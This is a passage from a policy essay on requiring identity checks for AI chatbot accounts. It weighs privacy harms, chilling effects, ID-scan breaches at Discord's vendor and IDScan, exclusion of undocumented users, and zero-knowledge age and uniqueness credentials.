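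Verifying a user's name reveals the most about someone with a free account and a throwaway email address, who may have chosen them to stay anonymous. It reveals less about a paying customer, whose card already identifies them, or someone who has typed their own name into the chat.

| Who might obtain the data | What they could get |
|---|---|
| AI company | Name and conversations, and in Anthropic's case a view of the ID images |
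| Outside verifier | ID and face images, but not conversations |
| Police | Either set, if the law lets them demand it |
| Opponents in a lawsuit | Either set, if a court orders it |
| Thieves | Whatever is stored in the system they break into |

A verified name also lets the police start with a person and ask what she has typed, much as FinCEN sends banks a suspect's name and asks for matching accounts. Without verified names, the police usually start with a suspicious account and ask who owns it. Searching by name is useful in a murder case, but it could also expose a journalist's research or a patient's questions about an abortion.

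Users can't easily judge these risks. IAPP's *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI* reports that they typically cannot tell who may see their conversations, under what limits or for how long. Conversations also leak. Tran and colleagues mention that WotNot, a chatbot provider, exposed over 340,000 private chat logs in 2024 through an unprotected cloud system. If each log had carried a verified name, anyone reading it would have known who wrote it.

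### Whether people ask less when identified

Nobody seems to have measured whether people ask an AI model fewer or different questions after an identity check. The nearest evidence concerns government surveillance. In June 2013 newspapers revealed that the US National Security Agency was collecting internet data on a huge scale. Penney's *Chilling Effects* found an immediate and statistically significant drop in visits to Wikipedia articles on topics likely to raise privacy concerns. Catherine Tucker, an economist, found that people in America's main trading partners searched Google less for terms that might interest a government, such as "anthrax", and for personal ones, such as "eating disorder" (Lawfare's *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*).

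The second finding is more relevant to AI accounts, because someone with an eating disorder has done nothing to interest an intelligence agency. But these people were reacting to front-page news about spies, and a user who shows ID to a company may worry much less.

South Korean public health centers let people take HIV tests anonymously. *Influence of anonymous HIV testing on national HIV surveillance* reports that 68.8 of every 10,000 anonymous tests in 2010 were positive, compared with about 20 in every 10,000 among people who suspected an infection and gave their names. The anonymous figure may be too high because the clinics could not tell when one person had taken several tests. Still, the gap suggests that anonymity attracts people with the most reason to be tested. *Hybrid STTR intervention for heterosexuals using anonymous HIV testing* cites earlier research in which many people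 who sought an anonymous test would otherwise have avoided testing.

Other studies suggest that chatbot users are hard to discourage. In *Disclose with Care* (2026), an experiment with 188 people, participants commonly told a chatbot interviewer more than they needed to about a sensitive topic. *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) reports that almost all interviewees shared more when a chatbot seemed to understand them, and that most did nothing to protect their privacy. Tran and colleagues' respondents doubted that their conversations would stay private but discussed their health anyway.

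These studies show that worrying about privacy often doesn't change what people type, but they don't test the effect of identity checks, because no participant had to prove who they were first. An identity check would most likely cause a small average drop in sensitive questions, which would hide a much larger drop among people who have something to lose, such as a teacher who is secretly an alcoholic or an asylum seeker who fears his own government. Anthropic already asks some users for ID during routine checks. If it chose those users at random, it could measure the effect by comparing how often they and everyone else asked about sensitive subjects in the following month.

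### Leaks of identity documents

The chat service Discord requires some users to pass an age check to see adult content. In October 2025, it announced that an intruder had accessed the records of 5CA, a company that handled its customer support. The breach may have exposed photographs of about 70,000 users' government IDs, according to Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025). 5CA had the photographs because its staff reviewed appeals from users who disputed a decision about their age.

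The size and cause of the breach are disputed. The attackers claimed to have 2.1 million IDs and to have got in through a support agent's account, while 5CA denied that anyone had broken into its systems, according to BeyondMachines' *Discord reports breach at third party customer service provider exposing user information* (2025). Discord called the larger numbers part of an attempt to extort money. In every account, the photographs leaked from the appeals process, not the age check itself. Appeals protect honest users from a faulty check, but someone has to look at the documents, so companies usually have to keep copies for longer.

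A much larger leak followed in 2026 at IDScan.net, a Louisiana company that makes software for shops, banks and other businesses to scan customers' IDs, mostly at a counter. On 1 September the journalist Brian Krebs reported that a criminal service called Nexus was selling scans of more than 153 million driver's licenses from the United States and Canada. He traced them to IDScan by asking friends and relatives where they had shown their licenses. Krebs (2026) reported in *Lawmakers Probe Data Security at ID Verification Firms* that the company later admitted an intruder had been in its cloud storage from 4 April to 2 September. Smalley (2026) reported in *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver’s license scans* that the stolen data also included about 10 million identification cards and more than 3 million travel or foreign documents.

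So many scans were available to steal because IDScan kept every scan by default. Customers on its cheapest plan could not change this setting, so the smallest businesses were the least able to delete scans. Craig Keefner, an industry analyst, considers this normal practice. In September, his group examined 26 vendors of ID scanning products and found that ten published nothing about how long they keep images.

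Besides harming privacy, this kind of leak can make other companies' identity checks easier to defeat. Some of the stolen scans include infrared and ultraviolet images, which show hidden security features that document readers test. Experts told Krebs that criminals could use these images as templates for forgeries that pass automated checks. Such forgeries would lower the identity barrier in the previous section's estimate.

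Two other incidents in 2026 were less serious than headlines suggested. In February researchers found nearly 2,500 files of code from Persona, the company that checks IDs for Anthropic and OpenAI, on a public server. The files contained no customers' documents, but they showed that Persona can run 269 kinds of check, including comparing faces with watch lists and searching for bad press about a person, according to Gioino (2026), in *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software*. Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, said that clients need not use them all. Neither AI company has published which ones it uses. In August a service called ClarityCheck left more than 9 million images in an open database, according to TechRadar's *Over 9 million facial recognition images leaked in major breach*, but they were faces and profile photographs, not identity documents.

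### Who the checks shut out

In 2023 the World Bank estimated that about 850 million people had no official proof of identity, down from its figure of 1.5 billion several years earlier. Many of them also have no internet access, so an ID check would keep far fewer people from using a chatbot, though nobody seems to have estimated how many. That number will grow as more of these people get phones, unless governments issue documents faster.

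Other people have a document that the verifier rejects. Anthropic does not accept temporary paper IDs or digital IDs, which affects people waiting for a replacement card and people whose country has moved its documents onto phones. A passport from an unsupported country such as Russia or China may also arouse suspicion, even if its holder has lived elsewhere for years. Identity checks could eventually exclude whole groups of users, as some banks have dropped whole groups of customers to save the cost of checking them.

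Software can also reject a genuine document or face. In 2019 NIST tested nearly 200 face recognition programs for differences between demographic groups. The rate of false rejections, in which the software fails to recognize the same person in two photographs, usually varied between groups by a factor of less than three. The rate of false matches, in which the software accepts two different people as one, often varied by a factor of 10 to 100 and was often highest for people from Africa and East Asia.

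The smaller difference, in false rejections, shuts out lawful users. Suppose a company asks a million lawful users for a selfie, half from a group the software wrongly rejects 1% of the time and half from a group it wrongly rejects 3% of the time. It would turn away 5,000 people from the first group and 15,000 from the second. If two-thirds of those rejected in each group passed on a second attempt, about 1,700 and 5,000 would still be locked out. The larger difference, in false matches, weakens the check because a straw buyer's passport is more likely to work for someone else from the same group.

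Teenagers seldom have a passport or driver's license with them, and many have neither. ChatGPT estimates users' ages so that teenagers don't have to prove theirs, but an adult it mistakes for a minor is left with the version meant for children unless they can show ID or pass a selfie check. By January 2026, 25 American states had active laws requiring age checks on adult websites, according to *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026), and the Supreme Court had upheld one such law 6–3. Krebs counted at least 27 states by December. Although these laws cover only adult websites, they get people used to handing over ID online and give firms experience in collecting it.

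Identity checks are a greater burden per person for small developers than for large companies. OpenAI's limit of one verification per person hardly affects a company with 500 employees but can stop a freelancer who has a personal project and two clients. Independent researchers may want several accounts to test whether a model treats poor and rich users differently, and those looking for weaknesses in its safeguards will send the kind of requests that trigger a check. Students and hobbyists may also have nobody to vouch for them the way a university can for its staff.

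Enforcing the checks could harm people who never use the service. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) warns that because VPNs and the Tor anonymity network can bypass age checks, lawmakers will be tempted to ban or block them, and perhaps to restrict open-source operating systems. A VPN ban could disrupt companies that rely on VPNs for remote work. Open-weight models would be an obvious next target, but restricting them would remove the main alternative for people who cannot pass a check.

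### Checking fewer people and keeping less data

Companies can limit the loss of privacy and access by asking for ID only after a risky request. This spares most users, and the previous section showed that a flagged user is then far more likely to be malicious. But the lawful users who still face a check are those who ask about poisons, drugs, weapons or hacking, often because they are nurses, novelists or worried parents. When they have to show a passport straight after such a question, they also learn that a person or software has read it. A risk-triggered check therefore discourages the people it affects more, though it affects fewer of them. Checking ID before giving access to a particular capability, as vetted access programs do, avoids this because users know about the check before they type anything.

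Deleting images after the check would have prevented much of the harm at IDScan. As Keefner points out, thieves cannot take millions of scans from a machine that never stored any. The timing of deletion matters, though, because Krebs's evidence suggests that the intruder was copying scans as they arrived. IDScan handled more than 21 million checks a month, so even if it had deleted every image after a week, someone with five months of access could have copied around 100 million scans, many of them of the same licenses. Only a system that never stores the image, or that reads it on the customer's own phone, prevents this kind of copying.

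Users also have trouble finding out what a company deletes. Discord told users that it would delete most IDs immediately, but an earlier version of its help page said that Persona, a vendor it was trying out in Britain, might store IDs for up to seven days. Persona's chief executive said that the company had deleted the data as soon as it finished processing them. Even after the image is deleted, the name stays on the account and links the user to their conversations.

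Hiring an outside verifier keeps users' passports separate from their conversations, so a thief has to break into two companies to get both. But it also puts documents from many services in one place. Persona works for OpenAI, Anthropic, Roblox and LinkedIn, and in November 2026 six members of Congress asked it and four other firms how they protect and share such data. Discord's leak happened at an outside company it used.

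### Proving one fact without a name

The most promising way to reduce the loss of privacy is a credential that lets someone prove a single fact, such as showing an AI company that she is over 18, without giving her name. McConvey (2026), in *More than 170M ID scans for sale on dark web*, argues that the IDScan breach strengthens the case for such credentials.

1. A government office that already knows her date of birth puts a credential on her phone. It lists facts about her, including "over 18", and carries a digital signature that only the office can make but anyone can test.
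2. The company's website asks her phone to prove that she is over 18, and sends a random number that it will use only once.
3. The phone computes a zero-knowledge proof. This is a piece of mathematics that convinces the company that the phone holds a credential with a valid signature and the entry "over 18", without revealing the signature or any other entry. The random number is built into the proof, so nobody can copy it and use it again.
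4. The company tests the proof with the office's published key, and learns only that the visitor is an adult.

The phone could send the signed credential instead, but each credential has a unique signature. Two companies could compare signatures and see that the same person had visited both, and the office could recognize the signature it had given Lena.

A similar method can show that each account belongs to a different person. Lena's credential also contains a long secret number, *s*. For each company her phone computes a code,

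code = H(*s*, company name),

where H is a function that is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. The phone sends the code with a proof that it comes from a genuine credential. Lena gets the same code every time she visits one company, so the company can refuse her a second account or keep her out after a ban. Another company receives a different code and cannot tell that the two belong to one person.

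An anonymous check that limits each person to one account could replace a name in the two cases where an identity check seems to help most, which are stopping banned users from returning and stopping companies from distilling a rival's model. Both depend on that limit, and the AI provider can enforce it without knowing who the person is. Straw buyers would still be a problem, because a distiller could pay people to use their phones just as it could pay them to use their passports.

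The credential cannot help the police trace a culprit. If Lena used the account to plan a poisoning, the company could give detectives only a code that doesn't identify her, and they would have to rely on her IP address, her payment details and what she had typed. For the same reason, the credential would do little to deter a user who fears arrest. It also cannot support vetted access for security work, where the company wants to know an applicant's employer and record.

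Designers can make users traceable again, but this weakens privacy. The phone could attach Lena's name in encrypted form, with a key that only a court or an independent body holds. Her privacy would then depend on how well the key holder resists pressure, and South Korea let investigators obtain users' names without asking a judge. The office could also keep a copy of *s*, which would let it work out Lena's code at any company. If it doesn't keep a copy, it must issue a new secret when she loses her phone. That gives her a new code everywhere, so a banned user could return by reporting a lost phone.

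These credentials are only starting to come into use, mostly to prove age. Google added zero-knowledge proofs of age to its Wallet app in 2025. That July, the European Commission published a design for an app that proves a user is over 18, and Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Spain agreed to test it. EU law requires every member state to offer residents a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. For identity checks, Anthropic and OpenAI still ask for a physical document.

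Credentials still exclude people without official documents, because the office has to see a document before issuing a credential. Credentials also require a fairly recent phone. Someone with a valid passport and an old phone can pass today's checks by borrowing a friend's phone for five minutes, but could not safely leave a credential on the friend's phone.
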